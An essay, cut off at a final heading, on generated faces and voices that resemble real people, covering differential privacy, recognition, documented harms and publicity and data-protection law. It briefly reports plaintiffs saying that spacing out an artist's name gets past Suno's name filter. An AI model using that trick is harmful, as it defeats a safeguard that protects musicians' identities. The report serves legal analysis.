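Developers have to choose whether the guarantee covers each picture or each person. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy, most work on images protects each picture separately. That is enough if each person has only one picture in the data. If Anna has eight, each can multiply the attacker's odds by e^ε, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per picture becomes ε = 8 for her. The attacker's maximum certainty then rises from 73% to 99.97%. At CASIA-WebFace's average of about 47 pictures per person, the guarantee provides practically no protection for a person.

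Knolle and colleagues trained diagnostic models at ε = 1 per record and found that, for some patients, attacks succeeded more often than that guarantee would allow for a single record. They recommend protecting all of a patient's records together.

Hospitals usually know which scans belong to which patient, but photographs from the web are harder to group. The guide points out that a developer could group them by who took them or by who appears in them. Grouping by photographer would not protect Anna if her friends posted most of her pictures. Grouping by the people shown might require running face recognition on everyone, which creates a new privacy problem, and a photograph of several people would belong to all of them.

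Outsiders also can't easily check a company's guarantee by examining its pictures. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues tested four ways of estimating ε from embeddings, using artificial data whose true ε they knew. Two of the methods gave large values even when the outputs for different people followed exactly the same distribution, which means the true ε was zero. One approach produced valid lower limits by choosing its test on one part of the data and running it on another. Such a limit can prove that a claimed ε is too low, but it can't confirm that the claim is true.

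### What it costs in image quality

To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how much each picture can change the network and add random noise to every change. This makes what the model learns less precise. Researchers usually measure the loss in quality with FID, a score that compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better).

*From Easy to Hard++* (2026) gives scores with and without the noise for four image collections. At ε = 10, FID was about two to three times as high with the noise, rising from 1.1 to 2.5, 5.7 to 11.6, 7.0 to 20.0 and 6.6 to 20.3. The pictures remained almost as useful for training classifiers, whose accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. But ε = 10 is a weak guarantee, as the table of ceilings shows.

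Stronger privacy guarantees reduce image quality further. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) uses the formula for a perfect denoiser, a weighted average of training pictures, for only a few steps of generation. Each output draws on a random part of the private collection, and a network trained on public pictures handles the remaining steps. With ε at 0.3 or below, the best FID among the settings it compares was 30.4. Earlier methods scored 9.8 and 14.3 at ε = 10, although scores on different collections are not strictly comparable.

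*Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) shows the effect on faces, using captioned celebrity portraits. Without the privacy noise, the model closely followed details such as skin tone, hairstyle and glasses. At ε = 1, the pictures had more visible flaws. Some of this loss is intended, because the noise is meant to hide details that belong to one person.

The published scores probably understate the difficulty of making realistic faces. *DP-SAPF* (2026) notes that some earlier work shrank celebrity portraits and medical images to 32 × 32 pixels. FID can also rank methods misleadingly. In tests by *StraightDP* (2026) on small pictures of handwritten characters at ε = 1, one method scored better than another when all the pictures were pooled (62.7 against 66.7) but worse when each kind of character was scored separately.

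Differential privacy may also degrade a model unevenly. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, point out that medical generators often fail to learn rare diseases and uncommon devices well even without privacy protection. Differential privacy is likely to make this worse, because a model that can learn only a little from each patient learns little about a disease that few patients have. A narrower guarantee might help. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) lets the model learn from blurred pictures without protection and protects only the detail that the blurring removed. It reports promising results, but a blurred portrait can still show someone's hair colour or skin tone, and the method would leave those traits unprotected.

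Many of the better scores also rely on a generator already trained on public pictures without any privacy protection. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* uses one trained on FFHQ to generate celebrity faces, and *DP-SAPF* starts from versions of Stable Diffusion. The value of ε then covers only the pictures added later, so people whose portraits are in FFHQ get no guarantee from it, however small ε is.

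## Who could recognize the person, and what could it cost them?

A generated face that resembles Anna usually harms her only if it reaches an audience, someone in that audience connects it with her, and she loses something as a result. Many leaked faces probably never reach an audience. The half-million pictures in DCFace, for example, exist to train face recognition software, and few people ever look at them.

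Other generated faces reach large audiences. *Outcry over AI images in drama series* (Cao, 2026) reports that *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, an AI-generated Chinese series with episodes of two or three minutes, had more than 40 million views when bloggers accused it of copying their faces. Nobody has measured what share of generated faces circulate this widely. Audience size matters less than whether the audience includes people who know the person.

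### Friends and family

People recognize faces they know much better than faces they don't. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* describes an experiment in which participants sorted 40 photographs into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. The photographs showed only two people, with 20 pictures of each. Twenty participants who knew neither person made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5. Participants who knew both made almost no mistakes.

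Familiarity also helps people recognize faces in poor pictures. *More than a sum of parts* reports that people matched faces in bad CCTV images to photographs with about 90% accuracy if they knew the people shown, and did significantly worse if they didn't. In *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, researchers enlarged the faces of bystanders reflected in a photographed person's eyes. Viewers who knew the bystanders matched these faces correctly 84% of the time, compared with 71% for viewers who didn't and 50% for guessing.

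These experiments used real pictures of the person, whereas a partial likeness gets some features right and others wrong. *Identity in the spotlight* (Searston and Carragher, 2026) came a little closer by showing only patches of faces. Participants saw four circular patches, one from each quarter of a face, and judged whether the fourth, taken from a different photograph, showed the same person as the other three. Knowing the person helped when the patches were in their normal places, but not when they were shuffled, and it made participants less accurate when the whole display was upside down. Anna's friends may therefore recognize her more easily in a face with her overall layout than in one with a few of her features scattered about.

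Police composites, the pictures made from witnesses' descriptions, are a better comparison. According to *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging*, they only need to be close enough for someone to recognize the person. With EvoFIT, a system that British and other police forces can use, a witness repeatedly picks the best faces from a selection and the software combines them. *Applied screening tests for the detection of superior face recognition* cites a study in which people named such faces correctly 45% of the time. The rate for a partial likeness is probably lower, because the witness was trying to capture one person. People who see a police composite also know that it shows a real person, whereas they have no reason to wonder whether a face in an advertisement does.

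Even so, the figure gives a rough idea of who is exposed. Suppose an advertisement with a face like Anna's reaches a random 100,000 of a country's 50 million people, and 500 people know her well. On average, one of them will see it. If each one who sees it has a 45% chance of recognizing her, the chance that at least one of the 500 will is about 36%. An influencer whose 500,000 followers know her face equally well could expect about 450 of them to recognize her in a similar advertisement.

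Friends also notice resemblances that training did not cause. In *AI generated character(s) accidentally resembling real life people* (2025), a discussion on Adobe's user forum, one participant recalls generating a picture that looked almost identical to a close friend who had no internet presence. KOCPC's *Japanese netizens used AI to generate images of Taiwanese men* (2024) describes a picture of a generic young man with black-rimmed glasses and a pearl milk tea, who many Taiwanese viewers said looked like a friend of theirs. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the arithmetic of chance matches.

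### Strangers, and the wrong Steve Grove

A stranger can link a face to Anna only if someone suggests a name or supplies a photograph to compare it with, and strangers are not good at that comparison. Searston and Carragher put people's average accuracy with clear, front-facing photographs of unfamiliar faces at 60% to 90%, depending on the task. *Learning Faces* mentions a field study by Kemp, Towell and Pike in which supermarket staff, who knew they were taking part in a study, failed more than half the time to notice that a customer's photo ID showed somebody else.

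Strangers may therefore accept a wrong name for a generated face, and in January 2026 many did. A masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had fatally shot a woman in Minneapolis. Users of X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the mask from frames of a bystander's video, and Grok invented the hidden part of the face. Tuquero (2026) reports in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that social media users then named the man in the pictures as "Steven Grove" or "Steve Grove". A real Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Missouri and had never been to Minnesota, resembled the invented face. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

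This is the best documented injury from an invented face, and the people who asked for the picture were not trying to depict Grove. But there is no sign that his photographs contributed to it, so the case shows that a chance resemblance can be dangerous, not that a model leaked his identity. The resemblance may not have been the main cause either. MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the origin of the name was unclear and that people also turned their anger on another Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, apparently just because he shared the name. The gun shop owner pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair, unlike the man in the picture.

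### Face search engines

A stranger can use a face search engine to look someone up without knowing their name. PimEyes, the best-known example, takes a picture of a face and returns pictures of similar faces, with links to the websites they appear on. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, notes that these links often reveal a person's name or employer. PimEyes's chief executive said in 2022 that it had indexed at most about 2.1 billion faces. In a test with a dozen journalists, most of the matches were correct, according to the Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate*.

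Ridgway and Malevé (2024), in *Synthetic Data and Reverse Image Search*, used PimEyes to search for faces from a website of generated faces. It returned similar faces, and the researchers struggled to tell whether these were real or generated, even after visiting the linked websites. They gave no figures. They also didn't start with generated faces known to resemble particular training subjects, so their test cannot show how often a search would lead to the right person.

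A face search would often lead to the wrong person. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 2.1 billion faces would produce about 2,100 chance matches. Anna might be among the results if the generator had leaked her features, but so might strangers whose pictures it never used. The search itself can also do harm. Wrong matches for the female journalists in the test often came from pornography sites, and anyone who trusted the results could have concluded that the journalist was the woman in the picture.

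### False association

Christine Li, a 26-year-old Chinese model, learned from her fans that *Peach Blossom Hairpin* had a villain with her face. In RTÉ's *'Clearly me'*, she describes her shock at watching the character slap women and mistreat animals. A stylist who asked to go by Baicai found that the same series had used his likeness for a "sleazy" antagonist. Both showed journalists their original photographs, which strongly resembled the characters. The series kept running for days with the disputed characters quietly replaced before the platform took it down.

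All three steps are visible here, but the resemblance probably did not arise by accident in training. Li believes that the makers used a set of photographs she had posted two years earlier. Cao reports that the bloggers recognized their outfits and make-up as well as their faces, which suggests that someone supplied their pictures as references. Li and Baicai had not been able to confirm who made the series.

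Two advertising cases are also ambiguous. A Taiwanese clothing brand, Life8, apologized and removed AI-generated images that resembled a real male model down to his tattoos and the shape of his eyes, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Model Image Sparks Portrait Rights Controversy in Taiwan* (2026). Matching tattoos make coincidence unlikely, but the summary does not give the cause. The influencer Arielle Lorre complained that an AI-generated woman in an advertisement for the skincare brand Skaind looked strikingly like her. TVOvermind's *Model Calls Out Fashion Brand For Plagiarizing Her Likeness With AI Photos* quotes the company's reply that its marketing team had taken the content from an AI platform without knowing that it showed a recognized person. If so, the advertiser did not choose Lorre, but the platform might still have built the figure from videos of her,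 which would make it closer to a deepfake that a customer used unknowingly.

### Sexual content

The documented injuries from sexual images come from deliberate deepfakes. In a lawsuit against xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, five plaintiffs allege that perpetrators used the companies' tools to turn photographs of them as minors into sexual images. The perpetrators chose their victims and, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), included one plaintiff's friend and another's stepfather.

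A generator could also give a training subject's features to an invented person in a pornographic picture. There seems to be no documented case of this, though it would be hard to detect. The subject would have to come across the picture or hear about it from someone who had, and that person might be reluctant to tell her.

### Lost work

Fashion models are losing work to generated people, but the losses reported so far come from replacement. Reuters interviewed 15 directors of modelling agencies and found that bookings were falling and photo studios were closing. Some brands use generated models that are not based on any existing person. Someone who loses a booking to a generated model loses the same amount whether or not the two look alike.

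SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, has a similar complaint about Tilly Norwood. In a statement quoted by ITV News, it said the character came from a computer program trained on the work of countless performers without permission or payment, and that using "stolen performances" puts actors out of work. This complaint depends on how the program was trained, whether or not Norwood resembles any one actor.

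A partial likeness could also make someone lose work in two other ways. Clients could avoid them, as Li fears will happen now that she is "associated with controversy". Baicai has the same worry, but neither is reported to have lost a job. Customers could also choose the likeness instead of paying for the real person. This second claim is more developed in the dispute over "I Run", a dance track by the producer Harrison Walker's project Haven, with a voice that sounds like the British singer Jorja Smith. Streaming services removed the track as it was heading for the UK and US charts. Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track* reports that the label alleges the AI was trained on her music and wants a share of the money.

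Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race* considers whether Walker steered Suno, a music generator, toward Smith's sound, whether Suno produced a voice like hers when asked for a "soulful" female voice, or whether the likeness was coincidental. If Suno did it without being steered toward Smith, this would be one of the clearest cases of a training subject losing money through a partial likeness. But many of Haven's posts promoting the track used the resemblance, whatever its origin, by carrying the tag #jorjasmith, so it is impossible to say how many listeners the voice alone would have attracted.

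### Distress

People can be distressed by recognizing their own likeness even if no one else does. The Scottish actress Briony Monroe told STV News that she had to sit down when she first saw the character Tilly Norwood. Norwood's looks change from clip to clip, and one medieval-themed picture struck Monroe most. The company behind Norwood says the likeness is coincidental. If so, Monroe's distress rests on a mistaken belief, but it is still real.

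Someone can also be upset that a company used their recordings, whether or not the result sounds like them. Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, recorded for the speech company Readspeaker, believing the work was for an accessibility tool. Two years later, a producer told her about "Iona", an AI voice on sale, apparently for any kind of voice work. She believes Readspeaker made it from her recordings and wants her voice removed. Her main objection is that she did not consent to this use. The company says it has a contract with her and has addressed her concerns. Her case differs from unintended resemblance because a voice built from one performer's recordings would be meant to sound like her.

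### Abuse images in training data

Survivors of child sexual abuse make the more serious claim that a model trained on images of their abuse injures them again through what it produces. One survivor sued xAI in August 2026, alleging that Grok generated new images depicting her, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* reports that she still receives official notices whenever old images of her surface online, so new images would add to an ongoing injury.

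A model may blend so many pictures that its output depicts no identifiable person. No one could then connect the output with a particular survivor, so the resemblance would not lead to injury through recognition. But the lawsuit alleges that the images do depict her, and that hash values, short codes computed from files to identify them, link Grok's output to known images of her. If so, Grok probably copied or edited existing pictures, which is worse than a partial likeness.

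The evidence about training is less direct. The suit's claim that the model probably took in abuse images posted on X is an inference from Grok's terms of service, which treat anything posted there as training material. If a survivor's images were in the training data but the output resembled nobody, she could still object to their use and suffer from knowing about it, but her objection would not depend on anyone recognizing her.

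## When does the law treat a partial resemblance as a person's likeness?

In the United States, someone who finds her likeness in a generated face or voice would usually rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, image, voice or identity. The rules vary by state. California, where some of the best-known disputes over imitation arose, has two versions. Section 3344 of its Civil Code applies when someone knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. Judges developed an older right that protects a person's identity more broadly. Under that right, the claimant must show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her.

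Neither version requires a set number of matching features. Courts ask whether people can identify the claimant from what the defendant published, and they have sometimes accepted that people could do so without seeing her face or hearing her voice.

### A racing car, two singers and a robot

In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a television advertisement for Winston cigarettes used a photograph of several racing cars. Lothar Motschenbacher was driving one of them, but his face was not visible, and the advertisers had changed the number on his car from 11 to 71. Some viewers still recognized the car by its unusual markings and assumed that Winston sponsored him. The trial judge rejected his claim because nobody could recognize the driver himself. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed because viewers could tell from the markings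 who was driving.

That photograph did show Motschenbacher, but the advertisement in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) contained neither Bette Midler's image nor her voice. Ford's advertising agency had a licence to use a song she had recorded. When her agent turned down the agency's request for her to sing it, the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to imitate the record as closely as she could. The Ninth Circuit rejected Midler's claim under the statute, because the voice in the advertisement belonged to the backing singer. But it held that the judge-made right protects a professional singer with a distinctive and widely known voice against advertisers who deliberately imitate it to sell a product.

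Tom Waits won a similar case against Frito-Lay in 1992, over a Doritos advertisement sung by a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years. The trial judge told the jury that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe he was singing, and that being reminded of him was not enough. Many partial likenesses would fail that test, including the blended faces that resemble the Chinese model Qihai only at first glance.

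A second Ninth Circuit decision from 1992, *White v. Samsung*, is more helpful to someone in her position. Samsung had advertised video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for Vanna White, the show's hostess. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but that a jury could still find that Samsung had used her identity, because the details together pointed to her. A jury later awarded her about $403,000. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the court to reconsider, objected that the decision gave celebrities a right over anything that brings them to mind.

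Under the *Waits* test, Anna could complain about a generated face only if it resembled her closely enough for viewers to believe they were seeing her. Under *White*, a combination of details that points to her might be enough, such as a mole, a hairstyle and a familiar pose. But *White* is not a safe guide to generated faces, because Samsung's advertisement depended on viewers getting the reference, while an advertiser who happens to generate a face with Anna's mole has made no reference to her.

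Intent also affects which claim a person can bring. The statute requires a knowing use, and *Midler* requires deliberate imitation of a voice. Under the broader judge-made right, California courts have said that an honest mistake is no defence. If the skincare brand Skaind did not know that its AI advertisement resembled the influencer Arielle Lorre, this would help it against a claim under the statute, at least for the period before she complained, but would help less against the broader claim. If the resemblance were pure coincidence, though, a court would first have to decide whether the company had used Lorre's identity at all, and none of the courts in these four cases decided that question.

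### Two cloned voice actors

The first major US ruling on AI voice clones concerned copies of particular people. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for clients they met on the freelance website Fiverr. They say the clients, who worked for the voice company Lovo, told them the recordings were for research or internal tests. Lovo then allegedly sold clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

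In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (July 2025), a federal judge in New York assumed these allegations were true and let some of the claims go ahead. These included claims under New York's right of publicity statute, which covers the use of a person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade. The judge accepted that an AI clone could count as a use of the person's voice. The judge also allowed claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices, and a copyright claim over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings.

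The judge dismissed the federal trademark claims because the voices were the product on sale and did not identify its maker. The claim that the clones infringed copyright failed because copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates it. The judge also dismissed the copyright claim about training because the actors had not explained it in enough detail.

The decision in Lehrman's case against Lovo helps people who are not famous, because his claim survived even though customers who chose the "Kyle Snow" voice had probably never heard of him. It offers little guidance on partial likeness, because Lovo allegedly built each clone from one actor's recordings and meant it to sound like that actor. Someone whose voice is one of thousands used to train a model would first have to show that the product uses her voice at all.

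### Greene's voice, or a radio host's voice

David Greene's case is closer to that situation, because the two sides disagree about whose voice NotebookLM has. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Complaint* (2026), filed for Greene in a California court, contains claims under both versions of the state's right of publicity, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. The lawyers allege that Google deliberately imitated Greene and made the result the default male host. They have no direct evidence that Google trained on his recordings, but infer it from his fame, the similarity of the voices, and Google's ability to collect radio programmes and podcasts. They also argue that his mannerisms could not have appeared in the product unless they were in the training data.

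That last argument is weak, because other broadcasters share some of those mannerisms. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that listeners also compared the voice with the former technology podcaster Leo Laporte and with the hosts of the podcast *Armchair Expert*. But a former colleague of Greene's whose hobby is identifying voices in commercials thought of him immediately. The forensic score of 53–60% is also better evidence than it sounds, because 50% doesn't represent chance. On that firm's scale, any score above zero means that the voices are similar, although similar voices can still belong to different people.

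If the voice is a paid actor's, as Google says, *Midler* would weaken Greene's claim under the statute, because the product would use the actor's voice, as Ford's advertisement used the backing singer's. Under *Midler*, the judge-made right could still apply if Google had told the actor to sound like Greene, but not if the actor simply sounds that way. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the newspaper that Greene need not prove that Google trained on his voice, but would have to show that enough listeners take the voice for his to affect his reputation or his ability to earn money from his voice. Adam Eisgrau of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress thinks Greene may lose if a jury hears only an "archetypal anchorperson's tone".

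The first ruling was about which court should hear the case. Google had moved it to federal court, arguing that Greene's claims were really about copied recordings. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (July 23, 2026). He found that Greene's claims concern NotebookLM's output, not the copying of recordings into it, and that copyright does not cover a voice. Google had also argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the imitating, but Breyer replied that its reasoning applies to imitation of a voice in general. He sent the case back to state court without considering the merits of Greene's claims.

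The ruling makes it harder for people to bring claims that are mainly about training. Breyer noted that if Greene were arguing that the copying itself was unfair competition, copyright law would override that part of the claim. A person in the training data can avoid this problem by basing her claim on the output, but then she has to show that the output resembles her.

Google next filed a demurrer, asking the state court to dismiss the case because Greene's claims would fail even if the facts he alleged were true. The judge overruled it in October 2026, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026). Greene can now try to prove his allegations, but no court has found that the voice is his or that Google copied it.

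### Musicians' names as keys

A lawsuit against the music generator Suno relies much less on close resemblance. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in a Boston federal court on August 31. They allege that Suno encoded musicians' identities in its model by pairing recordings with names during training. As a result, they say, typing a musician's name produces a song, a description and a picture that evoke that musician. They do not claim that any output reproduces a recording. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* reports that the complaint contains no copyright claim and that some of its 17 counts concern biometric privacy.

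This approach suits musicians who have sold the rights to their recordings, because a record company that owns a recording does not automatically own the performer's identity. The four say they claim no ownership of any genre or style, so their case depends on showing that Suno's songs evoke particular people and not just kinds of music.

The lawyers' examples are uneven. The name of the saxophonist Ed Calle produced two Latin jazz songs, and one of the descriptions mentioned saxophone. Anyone who had read one sentence about Calle might ask for something similar. The best examples involve voices. The lawyers say that the name "buddy guy" alone produced a song whose vocals had the blues musician's timbre, register and phrasing. They also compare two Chicago rappers. The real name of Common, who is known for reflective lyrics, produced a song with soul samples, while the name of Chief Keef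 produced something much harsher, so Suno was evidently using more information than "rapper from Chicago".

The lawyers argue that because they entered only a name, any identifying features in the song must come from Suno's design and training. The test shows that the system connects the name with a kind of music, but not that it learned the connection from the musician's recordings. When the lawyers entered "Camper Van Beethoven", the name of the band led by the plaintiff David Lowery, Suno's description resembled a 1988 *New York Times* review of the band. A program trained on such reviews could have written that description and requested matching music without using a recording by the band.

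Suno has said that it deliberately does not use artist names as a category of training metadata, and that its filters block them in prompts. The plaintiffs say that typing a name with spaces between the letters gets past the filter, and that some names work unaltered. When they typed "taylor swift" normally, Suno displayed a message that it had replaced the name with similar styles, such as "Country Pop". The plaintiffs treat this as proof that Suno recognizes the artist. But a filter has to recognize a name to remove it, so the message is not evidence of how the music model was trained.

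Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). It also argued that the musicians could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. On November 24, sixteen more musicians joined the suit, including The Chicks and the estate of the soul singer Sam Moore, adding living plaintiffs from ten more states. The judge denied Suno's motion the next day "in light of the new filing" (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*).

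The denial was probably a formality, though Houghton describes it as the judge keeping the case alive. Suno's motion challenged a complaint that the musicians had just replaced, and judges routinely deny such motions without deciding who is right. Suno can normally file a new motion. The theory that training encodes a person's identity therefore remains an allegation.

The new complaint also covers Suno's v6 model from September 2026, which the company says it built from scratch using only licensed music. The musicians allege that v6 still responds to their names, for example by producing accordion-led folk-punk for Franz Nicolay. Suno says its current models turn artists' names into general descriptions of musical characteristics. If both accounts are true, the dispute is about whether a company may use a name to look up a style, which is different from identity leakage.

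### The identity has to help sell something

A musician who proves that a model encodes her identity may still have to show that her identity was used to help sell something. Illinois law, which Isbell's group also relies on, protects private people as well as celebrities, but only against use of their identity for a commercial purpose. In *Huston v. Hearst* (2022), a magazine subscriber complained that the publisher Hearst had sold mailing lists containing her name and personal details. The federal appeals court for Illinois and neighbouring states rejected her claim because Hearst had not used her identity to persuade anyone to buy the lists or anything else.

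A training set is a lot like that mailing list. Suppose a company sells a face generator trained on 10 million portraits, including Anna's. Her portrait may have made the generator slightly better, and the company profits from that, but no customer subscribes because of Anna. The company has no reason to mention her and probably doesn't know her name. Under the reasoning in *Huston*, she would have no claim even if she could prove her portrait was used.

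She has a stronger claim if a shop uses a generated face that looks like hers in an advertisement. The use is then commercial, and the dispute is about whether the face is hers. The shop would be the obvious defendant, though, and the company that trained the generator would be harder to hold liable.

Isbell's lawyers try to get around this difficulty by arguing that Suno holds out the musicians' identities to the public. They cite its public statement that it trained on essentially all the good-quality music on the open internet, and its payments to people who publish tutorials on imitating particular artists. They also argue that traditional advertisers present a celebrity's identity to customers, whereas Suno lets customers call it up by typing a name. This argument is reasonable for a musician whose name attracts subscribers. It is much weaker for most of the "millions of musicians" whose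 identities Suno allegedly absorbed, because few customers will ever type their names. The lawyers answer that if a name works as a prompt, Suno itself has treated the identity as valuable. But a system may respond to a name even if no one pays for that ability.

Other companies are likely to rely on *Huston*. Google (2026) cited it in June when it asked an Illinois federal court to dismiss a lawsuit by musicians over Lyria, its music generator.

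### When friends recognize the face

In much of Europe, a person's control over her image is part of her personality rights, which protect dignity and privacy as well as income. These rights can apply even if she is not famous and the use is not commercial.

Germany's law on portraits, which dates from 1907, generally requires a person's consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays a picture of her. The law applies if her acquaintances could recognize her. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied it to an advertisement showing a football goalkeeper from behind, because people could recognize him by his build, posture and haircut. A court can order someone to stop using a picture without finding that they meant any harm. An advertiser's ignorance would therefore not defeat Anna's request to have an advertisement taken down, although it could affect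 her claim for damages.

But the goalkeeper and Motschenbacher were both actually photographed. When a picture shows someone else, the German court requires more. In a 2022 case about posters for a Tina Turner tribute show, it held that a picture of a lookalike can count as a portrait of the famous person if it creates a deceptively real impression that she is the person shown. Turner still lost, because artistic freedom protected the show's advertising and the posters did not claim she was involved. A generated face is more like a picture of a lookalike than a photograph of Anna. If courts treat it that way, a few shared features would not be enough, even if some of her friends noticed them.

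A Berlin court partly applied these ideas to AI in August 2025. A YouTuber had used an AI-generated voice that sounded like a well-known German dubbing actor, and the court awarded the actor €4,000, about what a licence would have cost. It compared the generated voice to a human impersonator's. The actor was famous for his voice and viewers recognized it, so the case gives little guidance about a voice that only close friends would recognize.

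French courts derive a similar right over one's image from article 9 of the Civil Code, which protects private life. The person must be identifiable, but recognition by people close to them can be enough. The protection extends to voices, and in 1975 a Paris court ruled for the actor Claude Piéplu after an advertiser imitated his distinctive voice. As in Germany, the established cases concern real pictures of the claimant or deliberate imitations, so a likeness that emerged from training would raise a new question under these rules.

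### New laws on digital replicas

Legislators have responded to deepfakes with laws on "digital replicas", computer-made versions of real people. These laws make it clearer that a synthetic voice or face can count as someone's likeness, but most require a fairly close resemblance.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Does it cover a partial likeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | A real or simulated voice that is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person | Yes, if people can readily identify her |
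| Illinois's amended publicity law, in force since January 2025 | A digital replica that a reasonable person would believe to be the individual | Only if people would take it for her |
| NO FAKES Act, a US federal bill (2025 text) | A highly realistic replica that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness | Only a close one |
| Denmark's proposed change to its copyright law (2025 draft) | Realistic digital imitations of a person's characteristics, such as face or voice | Probably only a close one |

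The 2025 NO FAKES text would create a national right against unauthorized replicas, but it would generally hold someone liable only if they knew that a replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. An advertiser who unknowingly used a generated face like Anna's would therefore have a good defence until she complained.

The Danish draft would give everyone, not just performers, a right against realistic imitations of them that others share without consent. This would help someone like Anna, who doesn't make a living from her face. But "imitation" suggests a copy of a particular person, and it is unclear whether it would include a generated face that resembles Anna when nobody asked for her.

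California's 2024 laws on replicas are narrower. One restricts contracts that let companies replace a performer's work with a digital replica, and the other protects performers who have died.

A New York law signed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose their use of "synthetic performers", generated people who are not recognizable as any real performer. The law gives no payment or control to the people whose pictures trained the generator.

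Makers of general-purpose generators are hard to hold liable under most of these laws. Tennessee's act allows claims against companies that supply a tool, but only if the tool's primary purpose or function is to produce particular people's likenesses or voices without permission. The NO FAKES text has a similar limit. Most uses of a face or music generator don't involve imitating a particular person. Isbell's group, which also sues under Tennessee law, could try to meet the test by arguing that Suno is really selling access to musicians' identities, but Suno's customers can make songs without naming a musician.

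## Do data protection and biometric laws cover people whose data shaped a model?

Publicity claims usually require a commercial use of someone's identity, which rules out most people whose portraits helped to train a generator. Data protection and biometric laws regulate how companies handle information about people, even when the output isn't used to sell anything. The most important ones for generated faces and voices are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The main dispute under the GDPR is whether a trained model still contains information about the people in its training data, while under BIPA it is whether training involved taking a measurement that could identify them.

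### Personal data in the EU

The GDPR applies to personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. According to its preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A person can be identifiable even if nobody knows their name. A clear portrait of Anna is personal data because her friends can recognize her in it and a face search engine may find her.

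A company that trains a generator on Anna's portrait therefore needs a legal ground. Consent is one, but a company that collects millions of pictures from the web can't easily ask everyone, so it will probably rely on its "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained the conditions for this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

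A developer of face generators could struggle to meet the last two conditions. Icons8 made its library of faces from portraits of 69 models who had signed releases, so a regulator might ask why a competitor needs millions of strangers. In weighing people's rights, regulators can also consider what Anna could reasonably expect, which depends on whether her portrait was public, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether she knew the picture was online. But developers can win this argument, as Meta did in May 2025, when an appeals court in Cologne refused to stop it from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users.

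### Is a trained model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if a finished model is anonymous, the GDPR gives Anna no rights over it. She can still complain about how the company collected her portrait.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models contain no personal data. These models break text into word fragments and store numbers that describe how the fragments relate. The authority reasoned that neither the fragments nor the numbers single out a person, even if the model sometimes produces a true sentence about someone. On this view, people have rights over what a chatbot writes about them but not over the model itself, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

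Five months later, in answer to questions from the Irish regulator, the Board declined to adopt any such general rule. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators have to assess each one. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from it or obtain such data from its answers, intentionally or not. The Board applies this test to every person in the data. It expects developers to document the steps they took to limit personal data in training, make people less identifiable, and protect the model against known attacks.

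The Board considers a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice to be clearly not anonymous. The voice clones that Lovo allegedly made of two actors would fit that description.

The Hamburg authority's view is hard to extend to image generators. Dar and colleagues found that a model had copied about a third of its training X-rays, so it must have retained information about those patients in some form. But the authority was writing only about language models, and its view may still hold for an image generator that copies nobody.

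### Identifiable to whom?

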